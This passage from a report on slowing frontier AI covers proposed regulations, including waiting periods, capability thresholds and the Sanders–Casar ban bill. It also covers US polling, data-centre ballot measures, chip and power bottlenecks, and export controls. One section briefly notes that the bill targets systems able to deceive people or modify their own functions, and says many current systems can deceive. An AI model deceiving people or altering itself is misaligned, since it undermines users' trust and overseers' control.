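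The fourth principle is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which developers could not use a frontier model much more capable than its predecessors to help build the next ones, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported that Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic's voluntary version lasts 14 days.

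How much time the wait would buy depends on how much the new model speeds up research. If research runs at rate r₀ with the old model and r₁ with the new one, a wait of W days delays progress by

delay = W × (1 − r₀/r₁)

If a new model made research 25% faster, a 90-day wait would delay research by 18 days. If the model doubled the speed, the delay would be 45 days. The delay grows as AI takes over more of the work, as it should under a rule meant to slow recursive self-improvement, but it can never exceed the length of the wait. A developer might also avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps, none of which counted as "much more capable". To prevent that, the agency would need to measure progress over several models.

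Under the fifth principle, regulators could stop the training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute. Its advantage is that, unlike a fixed FLOP limit, it doesn't loosen as algorithms improve. But it depends on tests, and OpenAI's tests have already missed failures. According to Diario TI, the essay leaves the thresholds to a qualified agency and suggests no values.

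Under the plan, Heron would need a risk assessment before training began. If tests on day 30 showed that Heron could break into well-defended systems, and the company's security was too weak to protect such a model, the agency could halt the run. If nothing went wrong, Heron would finish training on day 100. The company could sell it once it passed its tests, and use it to look for flaws in the company's own defences, but couldn't use it to improve Heron's successor until some time between day 160 and day 190.

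The fifth principle would pace the frontier most directly of the five, if the agency set its thresholds low enough to have an effect. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although the project had earlier imagined international coordination coming first.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development before writing rules for it. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced on 23 September, would also permanently forbid anyone to build or deploy superintelligence. The pause would cover work on advanced AI systems, which the bill's official summary defines as those trained using 10²⁵ or more operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

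Under the bill, Heron's run would have to stop at once, whatever its tests showed, and so would a run one-fiftieth its size. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and smaller systems could continue, but the pause would reach well below the frontier.

The pause is described as temporary but has no end date. It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, so its length would depend heavily on the president. A president who disliked the pause could try to fill the posts quickly and issue lenient rules, while one who favoured it could leave posts empty and keep it going for years.

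After the pause, Heron's developer would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before releasing the model to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people or to modify their own functions. Read literally, this ban might cover models already on sale. Claude Opus 4 raised concerns about biological weapons in 2025, and many weaker systems can deceive people.

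Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence before introducing the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their early summary, included any system that could match human abilities across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The version they introduced covers systems that exceed human abilities in most domains, according to their press release, published in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A separate test covers systems capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

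The later wording is better, because a good general-purpose model in 2026 could arguably have met the first one. It still doesn't specify which domains count, or whether a system must outperform an average person or an expert. A developer also can't run these tests on a model that doesn't exist yet, so the department would have to use the plan submitted before development to predict whether Heron was likely to cross the threshold.

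The bill's penalties are much harsher than those in any of the laws already enacted. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means dissolving a company or taking away its right to do business. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Outside the United States, the bill could only direct the government to seek agreements and use tools such as export controls.

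Several employees of AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. But the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Forkast described it as more of a legislative marker than a near-term threat, noting that it had no cosponsors. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors but called for a more measured approach.

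The November elections improved the bill's prospects somewhat. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, argues that the new Congress may soon discuss how to pause AI rather than whether to. He campaigns for a moratorium, so his prediction is partly a hope, but he can point to Representative Yassamin Ansari, who wants a pause and a superintelligence ban at the top of the Democratic agenda from the first day.

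### Who would hold the brakes?

Critics of Amodei's plan suspect that Anthropic would end up regulating its rivals. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a conservative commentary, claims that the outside auditors would come from a network of safety organisations with financial and personal ties to the company. In Freedom Bunker's report, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that large companies can afford the lawyers that complicated rules require, so they would write the rules and shut out smaller competitors.

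Amodei replies to the second complaint that his rules would exempt smaller companies. The exemption helps a small company only until it approaches the frontier, when it would bear the full burden of the rules while trying to catch up. However, two of his proposals would be odd if he only wanted to hobble competitors. The waiting period would bind Anthropic whenever it had the best model, and companies would remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even when they complied with the rules.

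The complaint about auditors deserves more attention, even from people who distrust its source. Few organisations can evaluate frontier models, and many of their staff know people at the companies. Congress could require evaluators to disclose their funding, bar them from holding shares in AI companies and let the government assign them to developers. Government testers would avoid some of these ties, but their agency would have to compete with the companies for scarce experts.

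Le Pogam also calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure, because Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but doesn't discuss the officials who could switch it off. Anthropic's earlier policy framework did acknowledge the danger, warning against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power". A defined procedure would help, especially if a company could appeal to a court while the halt stayed in place. Sanders and Casar would give their department a board of scientific advisers.

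Neither arrangement would make an unwilling government act. Under Amodei's plan, a regulator appointed by an administration that wanted to encourage AI could approve every run. An automatic rule, such as a fixed waiting period or a pause that starts when the law takes effect, depends less on the regulator's judgement, but it also stops harmless projects. Congress could combine the two by making the wait automatic and requiring the agency to explain publicly whenever it shortened the wait. Before buying the chips for Heron, the company would then know the minimum delay, and outsiders could see why the government had shortened it.

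## Does public opposition slow AI development?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and in November 2026 voters in nearly every community with data centres on the ballot chose to restrict them. So far, this opposition has had more effect on where companies can build data centres than on which models they train. Public opinion changes a developer's behaviour only if people care enough to vote on the issue, campaigners organise them, the officials they elect pass laws, and those laws apply to AI development.

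### What Americans say about slowing, pausing and stopping

In July 2023, a YouGov poll of 1,001 people found that 72% of American voters wanted slower AI development and 8% wanted it faster (Axios, *Exclusive poll*, 2023). A think tank that favours caution commissioned the poll, but later polls by news organisations had similar results. Developers kept scaling up their training runs in the following years, so majority support for slowing down isn't enough by itself to slow development.

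The size of the majority depends heavily on the alternatives that pollsters offer. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) described a pause with a condition for ending it. Politico's pollsters offered a choice between a pause and continued development, in a survey reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, the alternative to caution was staying ahead of China. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked only about the speed of development, in a survey reported in Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Gallup asked about safety rules.

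| Poll | Sample and date | What people were choosing between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 3,128 adults, April–May 2025 | Keeping safety and data security rules even if AI develops more slowly, or faster development with fewer rules | 80% for keeping the rules |
| Verasight | 1,509 adults, 30 July–4 August 2025 | Supporting or opposing a "temporary pause" on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% for, 16% against |
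| Fox News | 1,001 registered voters, 12–15 December 2025 | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Politico, in The Blaze | 2,064 adults, 13–15 September 2026 | Pausing AI development to reduce risks, or continuing | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| AP-NORC, in Los Angeles Times | US adults, published October 2026 | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slow | 64%, 27% and 8% |

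Support for a pause was 19 points lower in the Politico poll than in Verasight's a year earlier, even though opinion of AI had soured in the meantime. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. The drop is therefore more likely due to the polls' wording than to a change in opinion. Verasight told people that experts had proposed the pause and that it would end once regulations were in place, while Politico's respondents had to weigh a pause against continuing development. A politician who defends an open-ended pause should probably expect support closer to Politico's figure.

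David Krueger, who campaigns for a moratorium, cites the Politico poll and a Wall Street Journal poll from the same month when he claims that Americans across the political spectrum favour a pause. More people do want a pause than don't, but support in the Politico poll fell short of a majority, and Trump voters split 44% to 40%, which is close to a tie in a sample of that size.

Far fewer people want AI stopped than slowed. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, very few wanted to stop it completely, and most thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Many respondents therefore wanted both to slow down and to stay ahead, and the survey didn't make them choose. When Fox News asked people to choose, they favoured caution by four to one, although "careful" development doesn't sound like much of a sacrifice. Competing with China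 also ranked fairly low in the AP-NORC poll, where slightly under half of adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to do so, compared with about eight in ten for keeping AI under human control.

Poll results on extinction risk depend heavily on the answer scale. In the Politico poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and 37% called the risk significant or almost certain. The 37% figure is close to the result of an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, in which 33% saw a high risk of extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

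Advocates of a treaty have less public support. In Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), 77% of 1,002 registered voters said in May that it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, but they split 51% to 49% on whether the US should coordinate with other countries. Six in ten Republicans preferred that the US act alone.

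### Opinion in China and elsewhere

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries. In a spring 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, half of adults in the United States and in Italy were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16% in South Korea and a median of 34% across the countries surveyed.

Pew's survey did not cover China. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos warns that its Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the population. Respondents may also be guarded about criticising a technology their government promotes. In an early 2023 study by the accounting firm KPMG, 86% of respondents in China were confident in their government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 70% in India, 49% in the United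 States and 45% in Britain.

The answers to these questions suggest that public pressure is likely to slow American developers before Chinese ones, if it slows either, although none of the questions was about a pause.

### People keep using AI

People are using AI more even as they worry about it more. Fox News found that 48% of voters used AI at least monthly in December 2025, up six points since June, while the share who were extremely or very worried about it had risen seven points in two years, to 63%. Frequent use doesn't seem to make people more accepting of AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline*, opposition to local data centres among heavy AI users rose from 48% in February and March 2026 to 60% in the summer, the same as among light users.

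In the ABC poll, 57% of Americans said that AI was bad for society, and half said it was good for them personally. These views can be consistent. If someone gives up a chatbot, they lose a useful tool and the developer loses only one customer among hundreds of millions, so a person can sensibly keep using it while wanting a rule that binds everyone. But subscriptions also help pay for the next model, so customers are funding development that many of them tell pollsters they want slowed.

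### Campaigns against superintelligence and against data centres

The best-known public appeal is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. More than 100,000 people have signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, former US national security adviser Susan Rice and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist.

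The statement gives the public a veto but doesn't say how to measure public support or which steps towards superintelligence a developer would have to stop taking. The institute has since become more specific. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) asked every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and halt recursive self-improvement.

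In March 2023 the same institute published an open letter, signed by famous people, asking for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but no leading developer paused. The campaign now has more support from politicians. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reported that Sanders and Bannon headlined the same Washington forum in September 2026.

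Opponents of data centres have a big practical advantage because they can win one town at a time. In Wilmington, Ohio, campaigners needed 1,122 valid signatures to force a vote on rezoning land for a data centre, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* (2026). An Ohio-wide ban on data centres above 25 megawatts needed 413,487 signatures and missed the 2026 ballot. Local votes also became attractive after Maine's governor vetoed a statewide pause in April. *Data Centers Are on the Ballot* (Clark, 2026) describes how Conserve Ohio, founded by a Republican and a left-leaning independent, helped put proposed bans before voters in 10 towns.

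### What the ballot measures did

Krueger writes that 40 of 41 data-centre measures went against the industry on 3 November. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) confirms this result for 41 measures in 10 states, although other trackers list as many as 47. The measures varied widely. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) details the 21 in that state, Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026) covers the eight in Maine, and The Brockovich Report's *Data Centers Are On The Ballot This November* describes several elsewhere.

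| What voters decided | Where |
|---|---|
| Ban all new data centres | Granville, Hubbard and Upper Sandusky, Ohio; Alhambra, California; Edgewater, Florida |
| Ban those above 25 megawatts | Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon, Pataskala, Piqua, Sunbury and Trenton, Ohio; Ottawa, Kansas |
| Ban those above another limit | Urbana, Ohio (7.5 megawatts); North Berwick, Maine (25,000 square feet); El Dorado and Emporia, Kansas ("high impact" centres) |
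| Pause development temporarily | Eliot, Freedom, Peru and Wiscasset, Maine (any size); Brownfield, Sabattus and Wells, Maine (larger projects) |
| Require a public vote on large projects | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin |
| Add reviews or conditions | Monroe Township and Sprigg, Ohio (zoning review); Perry, Ohio (noise rules, and financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks) |
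| Reverse a rezoning or reject an agreement | Wilmington (four votes) and Ashville, Ohio |
| Reject a proposal to allow data centres | Monroeville, Ohio (advisory); Boulder City, Nevada |
| Reject extra review of large industrial projects | Harwood, North Dakota |

Voters in Illinois and New Jersey backed limits too. Many places still allow smaller centres, and some of the pauses on construction last only 180 days, so Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) exaggerated when it reported that voters everywhere except Harwood had banned construction or halted all planned facilities. Harwood has about 800 residents and already had a project in progress. Its leaders argued that restrictions would reduce the town's revenue, according to Trish's *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* (2026).

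The margins averaged 49 points, but the electorate was tiny. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, counted 265,967 votes on all the local measures, about a quarter of 1% of the turnout in the 2022 midterms. Residents had petitioned for more than half of the measures, so opposition in those places was already organised. But national polls also show opposition. In a September poll by the University of Massachusetts Amherst, 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community and 11% supported one, according to HPPR's *Data center backlash set to sway midterm elections* (2026). Pew found that six in ten would be uncomfortable with one in their area.

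### AI itself, or power bills?

Krueger argues that the voters were not only objecting to higher power bills and new server farms, but also want a pause on AI itself. But the measures limit megawatts, floor space and water use, and apply equally to a building that trains a frontier model and one that streams films.

Organisers and reporters mostly heard concerns about costs. Jamil Davis of Black Voters Matter told Mother Jones that people almost always raised utility bills and data centres when he knocked on doors in northern Florida. WVXU's environment reporter linked the Ohio results to affordability, and also cited complaints about noise, pollution, water use and secretive local deals. In a June Reuters/Ipsos poll, 77% of Americans were concerned that data centres would raise electricity costs, according to BTPM's *Where voters stand on state ballot measures* (2026).

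Some evidence also supports Krueger's view. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that most voters in its exit poll thought AI did more harm than good, and that these voters opposed a data centre in their community. Voters who expected AI to help society were more open to one. In the ABC poll, about two-thirds of respondents opposed new data centres anywhere in the country. Local noise and water use can't explain that, though fear of higher bills might.

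The exit poll can't show which attitude came first. A resident whose bill has doubled may well decide that AI is bad for society. Dislike of the technology also seems an incomplete explanation, since Annenberg found that people who use AI heavily opposed data centres just as often as those who use it a little. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* treats fear of AI and anger at data centres as two separate kinds of opposition, which seems about right.

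The reasons for opposition matter because they call for different remedies. A developer can answer complaints about electricity bills by paying for its own power plant, but that would do nothing for people who fear losing control of AI, and the developer might then build even faster.

### Candidates who ran on moratoria, and the money against them

Krueger's best example of a candidate who won on a moratorium is Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who unseated Governor Greg Abbott of Texas. Election reporting mostly supports him. CBS News says she made data centres a central part of her campaign. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a Reuters report that Democrats who ran partly on a moratorium won the governorships of Texas and Georgia. But Abbott had by then adopted a restriction himself, pausing new data-centre connections to the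 Texas grid during an energy audit, according to Slade and colleagues.

Krueger's other example is Kelly Ayotte, New Hampshire's Republican governor, who called for a moratorium in September and won re-election. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted by about five points after calling him "the face of data centers". Brown's ads promised to make data centres pay the full cost of their electricity. Both results show that candidates can win with these positions, in Ayotte's case as a Republican, but not that the positions won them the races.

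Slade and colleagues, who write for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, count at least 47 winning congressional candidates who backed a federal moratorium on data centres. They don't say how many such candidates lost. Democrats did well across the country, so any position that many of them held would have produced a long list of winners.

Voters cared about the issue, although it wasn't their main one. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reported that 56% of respondents in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two, so the result doesn't show what voters objected to. In a Marquette poll in Wisconsin before the election, data centres ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

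The industry and its allies spent heavily on elections. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, gave $474 million to Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates, a record for an individual in a single election. About $224 million of it went to Texas, where both of his preferred candidates lost. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 and has supported candidates of both parties. But the industry is divided. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports AI safety rules.

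The industry's money seems to have had very little effect on the local votes. The industry lost 40 of 41 contests, although the campaign group Data Center Resistance claims that technology companies and their allies outspent residents by about 100 to 1. Money would still seem to have had little effect if the true ratio was far lower. These contests are a poor guide to the influence of the industry's money in Congress, because donations can buy access to a legislator whatever voters think of data centres.

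### Has opposition reached the developers?

Local officials have the clearest reason to change their behaviour. In Ohio, voters in Piqua banned large data centres and recalled three city commissioners on the same day, and voters in Urbana recalled their mayor. But WVXU reports that Ohio projects that already have permits or are under construction will largely go ahead. State law often protects developers' existing approvals. The National Law Review expects existing data centres to become more valuable as new ones get harder to build, so companies that already have plenty of capacity may benefit. Developers can also move to another town or state. It is too early to say how much computing capacity the measures will prevent from being built.

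The most popular limit, 25 megawatts, keeps the largest campuses out of a town but doesn't rule out training an advanced model there. If each H100-equivalent needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, a 25-megawatt site can run roughly 18,000 of them. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, they could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in under a week. A run the size of Grok 4's would take about 320 days, or less if the company linked several sites.

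State and national laws could do more, but legislators have agreed most easily on electricity. In September the House of Representatives voted 417 to 3 for a bill meant to keep the power costs of data centres from falling on other customers, but the bill stalled in the Senate. Since the election, Hinojosa has repeated her promise of legislation on data centres. Neither measure would stop a company from training a more capable model in a building it already has. The Sanders and Casar bill would, but Congress has not passed it.

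Public opinion may have made OpenAI and Anthropic more willing to ask for regulation. But both companies gave security and alignment as their reasons for holding back training in 2026, and neither has said it stopped a run because the public wanted it to.

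## Do shortages of chips, power and data centres hold development back?

A company may have less computing power than it wants because it is waiting for chips. A country may have less because it has never had a large data centre, or because suppliers refuse to sell to it. Only the refusal to sell is a policy of restraint. The waiting company would build faster if it could, and the country without data centres has usually never had to decide whether to restrain development.

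Shortages have probably slowed the leading developers so far, because suppliers could not fill all their orders, but they have not stopped the developers' growth. The record for computing capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. It rose from about 80,000 H100-equivalents at a Google site that month to about 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus site in May 2026.

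### Which link in the supply chain is tightest?

Manufacturers make advanced AI processors with lithography machines, which print tiny patterns on silicon using extreme ultraviolet light. Memory makers stack memory chips into high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. A packaging plant joins the processor and the memory, and the finished chips run in data centres that need a large electricity supply.

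| Link | Suppliers | Time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML alone, for extreme ultraviolet machines | Work on a new Dutch site began in September 2026, with the first phase due in 2029 |
| Fabrication | Mainly TSMC, with Samsung and Intel as alternatives | TSMC announced an extra plant in October 2026, for production in the first half of 2028 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, with China's CXMT starting up | Usually two years or more for a new plant |
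| Packaging | Mainly TSMC, with Intel as a rival | Intel is expanding for customers' 2027 products |
| Grid connection | Normally one utility or grid operator per site | Up to seven years for the largest sites in northern Virginia, by a 2024 estimate |
| Generation | Three companies make most large gas turbines | Often several years from order to delivery |

ASML sold 17 extreme ultraviolet lithography machines in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). It plans to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and another 30% in 2028 but still expects to fall short of demand in both years, according to CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026). Upgrades to machines already in customers' plants will help in the meantime. A machine delivered today adds chips only after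 the customer has installed it, so the lithography shortage probably matters more for 2028 than for 2026.

Chip manufacturing capacity is currently short. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported that TSMC was short of capacity in the third quarter for its two most advanced processes and for its CoWoS packaging technology. The company is spending $60 billion to $64 billion on plant and equipment this year, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). It has nearly 25 building projects under way, according to 张's (2026) Chinese-language account of its earnings call, *台积电法说会*.

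A packaging shortage can hold up deliveries even when the chips are ready. But in October TSMC's chief executive hinted that the company would help customers who couldn't get enough packaging from Intel, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*. This suggests that packaging isn't TSMC's worst bottleneck. Memory makers are also rushing to expand, and ASML, which sells chipmaking equipment, expects its memory-related sales to rise by about 75% this year.

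The best evidence that demand for chips exceeds supply comes from Nvidia. In November the investment bank Jefferies forecast that new US export rules might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, replied that its order backlog was so long that the rules would not affect revenue at all, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). She had an obvious reason to reassure investors, but her claim is consistent with what ASML and TSMC report.

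Electricity is a different kind of limit because a developer with enough money can partly get around it. The largest data centres proposed in the first half of 2026 would generate all their own power, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026). Their developers would not have to wait for a grid connection, though they may have to wait for turbines. In Virginia, the legislature's audit commission found that unconstrained demand for power would double within ten years, and that building enough to meet even half of the demand would be "very difficult to achieve" (Getlen, 2026, *New York’s Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses*). In late 2026 the supply of chips therefore seems to limit how much AI computing the world can add, while power mostly affects where that computing is located and how soon each site opens.

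Governments could use the same bottlenecks to slow AI on purpose. Three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, argue in Mint that controls on lithography machines, rare earths and chips capable of training AI could sustain a global pause for a decade or more. ASML depends on one German company, Zeiss, for its mirrors. Even a technologically advanced country would probably need over a decade to replicate the supply chain, according to If Anyone Builds It. The professors concede that the pause might not last unless governments first thoroughly counted the chips already in use.

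### What data-centre moratoria stop

By August 2026, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause new data centres, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026). *Data Centers* (Urbano, 2026) reported that in one week in September, eight more local governments approved pauses and Woodford County adopted Kentucky's first permanent ban. The November ballot measures added dozens of restrictions.

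Local pauses typically stop new applications. In North Carolina, more than 30 local governments have stopped accepting or approving requests such as rezonings and site plans for up to a year (Carolina Journal, *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences*). Developers there who already have approvals can generally carry on, as in Ohio. Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI has built some of the world's largest AI data centres, chose a short pause over a one-year moratorium (BDC Network, *Memphis opts for short-term data center pause instead of one-year moratorium*, 2026).

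Local governments often prefer pauses because bans are easier to challenge. Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) argues that a permanent or absolute ban would almost certainly fail in court because it excludes a lawful use of land, although the law varies by state and few cases have been decided. If that is right, some of the bans that voters passed in November may not survive. Several places have also rescinded or replaced their pauses after developers sued, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*. KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026) reports that commissioners in Hood County, Texas, rejected a pause after a state senator threatened legal action.

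New York has the first statewide moratorium. The legislature had passed a one-year halt on permits for data centres drawing more than 20 megawatts, but in July Governor Kathy Hochul instead issued a narrower order that pauses state environmental permits for new hyperscale (very large) data centres for up to a year. Oregon's governor asked her state's environmental regulator to pause permits, a request that DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* called a de facto moratorium.

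Texas matters much more for AI because of the amount of building planned there. Getlen gives figures from the market research company Cleanview:

| State | Operating | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 7,036 MW | 98,633 MW |
| Virginia | 17,378 MW | 36,406 MW |
| New York | 205 MW | 9,797 MW |

The New York order could delay at most the 9,797 megawatts planned there, and less if some projects already have their permits. Governor Abbott's pause on new grid connections in Texas could affect ten times as much, but it is temporary and doesn't by itself stop a developer from building a site with its own power plant. These figures overstate what a moratorium could prevent, because many planned projects would never have gone ahead anyway.

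Two identical bills in Congress would go further, halting construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. Senator Sanders introduced one in March and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the other in June. Neither has passed, and both would let data centres already in operation keep running.

It is hard to say how much capacity the moratoria have cancelled. Uptime Institute found that developers proposed giant data centres in the first half of 2026 at about 2025's record pace, but North America's share of the proposed power fell from 80% to 64%. If total proposed power held steady, North America's fell by about a fifth. The shift could mean that some projects moved abroad, but it could equally mean that other regions started planning bigger sites. New York's order came too late to affect the figures.

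Opponents of moratoria say that a blocked project simply moves. Two Republican legislators in North Carolina predicted that data centres refused there would go to Virginia or overseas. This argument is more convincing while chips are scarce, because a chip that can't go to one site has buyers elsewhere, and a local ban then changes only where it runs.

### What would a freeze on new construction prevent?

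Colossus 2, xAI's site in Memphis, can show what a national freeze would and would not prevent. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the site's IT power, the electricity available to its computing hardware, as about 946 megawatts in November 2026. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

At 1.4 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the site holds

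946,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 676,000 H100-equivalents

If each does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the site performs about 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, would take

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (5.8 × 10²⁵ per day) ≈ 9 days

Epoch's power estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the time could easily be anywhere from 6 to 12 days. The chip count is probably too low, because newer chips do more work per kilowatt and the 1.4-kilowatt figure includes cooling, which IT power excludes. Epoch had projected about 1.1 million H100-equivalents at the site by July, which would cut the time to about five days.

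A freeze on new construction would therefore leave plenty of capacity for training at today's largest known scale. The trend in training compute puts the largest runs in mid-2026 at 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and even a run of that size would take about six weeks at Colossus 2, assuming the lower chip count. The freeze would start to limit developers when they wanted much larger runs. A run with five times as much compute, which the trend implies for mid-2027, would take seven months.

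Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents if trends held. No existing site has that many. Epoch projects 3.5 million at a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, in November 2027 and 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana in January 2028. In 100 days, Hyperion could complete a run of about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 60 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

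A freeze would stop runs of that size only if it covered unfinished buildings. Epoch includes a planned site only once construction has started, so both sites are already under way. A freeze that exempted work in progress would let developers finish them, and would limit training only after about 2028. A freeze that halted work at once would prevent the largest single-site runs of 2027 and 2028, although developers might link existing sites to make up some of the difference.

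Companies could also put better chips in the buildings they already have. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the previous generation, Blackwell. If that holds up, replacing Blackwell chips with Rubin would add more computing power to a site than doubling its size. A government that wanted to hold computing power constant would have to restrict chip deliveries as well as construction.

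If capacity were fixed, a longer training run would still leave developers with fewer chips for paying customers and research. That could slow progress even if every run remained possible.

The current local moratoria are far from having this effect. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will probably ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Epoch's figures for Colossus 2 imply roughly 0.9 kilowatts for each, or about 20,000 megawatts in total. Developers have plans for nearly seven times that capacity in Texas and Virginia alone. Even if most of those projects are never built, towns and counties would have to block a great many sites to leave the chips without a data centre to run in.

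### US chip controls on China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 to limit what Chinese companies can build. It sets no matching limit for its own developers.

In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, an older chip. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) sets out the terms that followed in January. The Commerce Department now reviews each application separately, whereas before it presumed it would refuse. Shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half the number sold for use in the United States or reduce the supply to American customers. Buyers must screen their own customers, an independent US laboratory must test the chips, and the US government collects a 25% tariff as the chips pass through the country.

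By May 2026 the department had approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for sale to China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records list them as "Approved, not shipped". Eastland and Ford reported in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD had permission to buy 272,000 of them.

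Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then announced in November that it had stopped shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Nvidia gave no reason. Beijing had also been turning the chips away to encourage companies to buy Chinese ones, so part of China's shortage results from its own industrial policy. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland.

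#### The November rule on renting

Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries, but a new rule closed much of this route on 19 November. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau said the rule would stop companies from using remote computing to get around the limits on physical shipments (BIS, 2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country.

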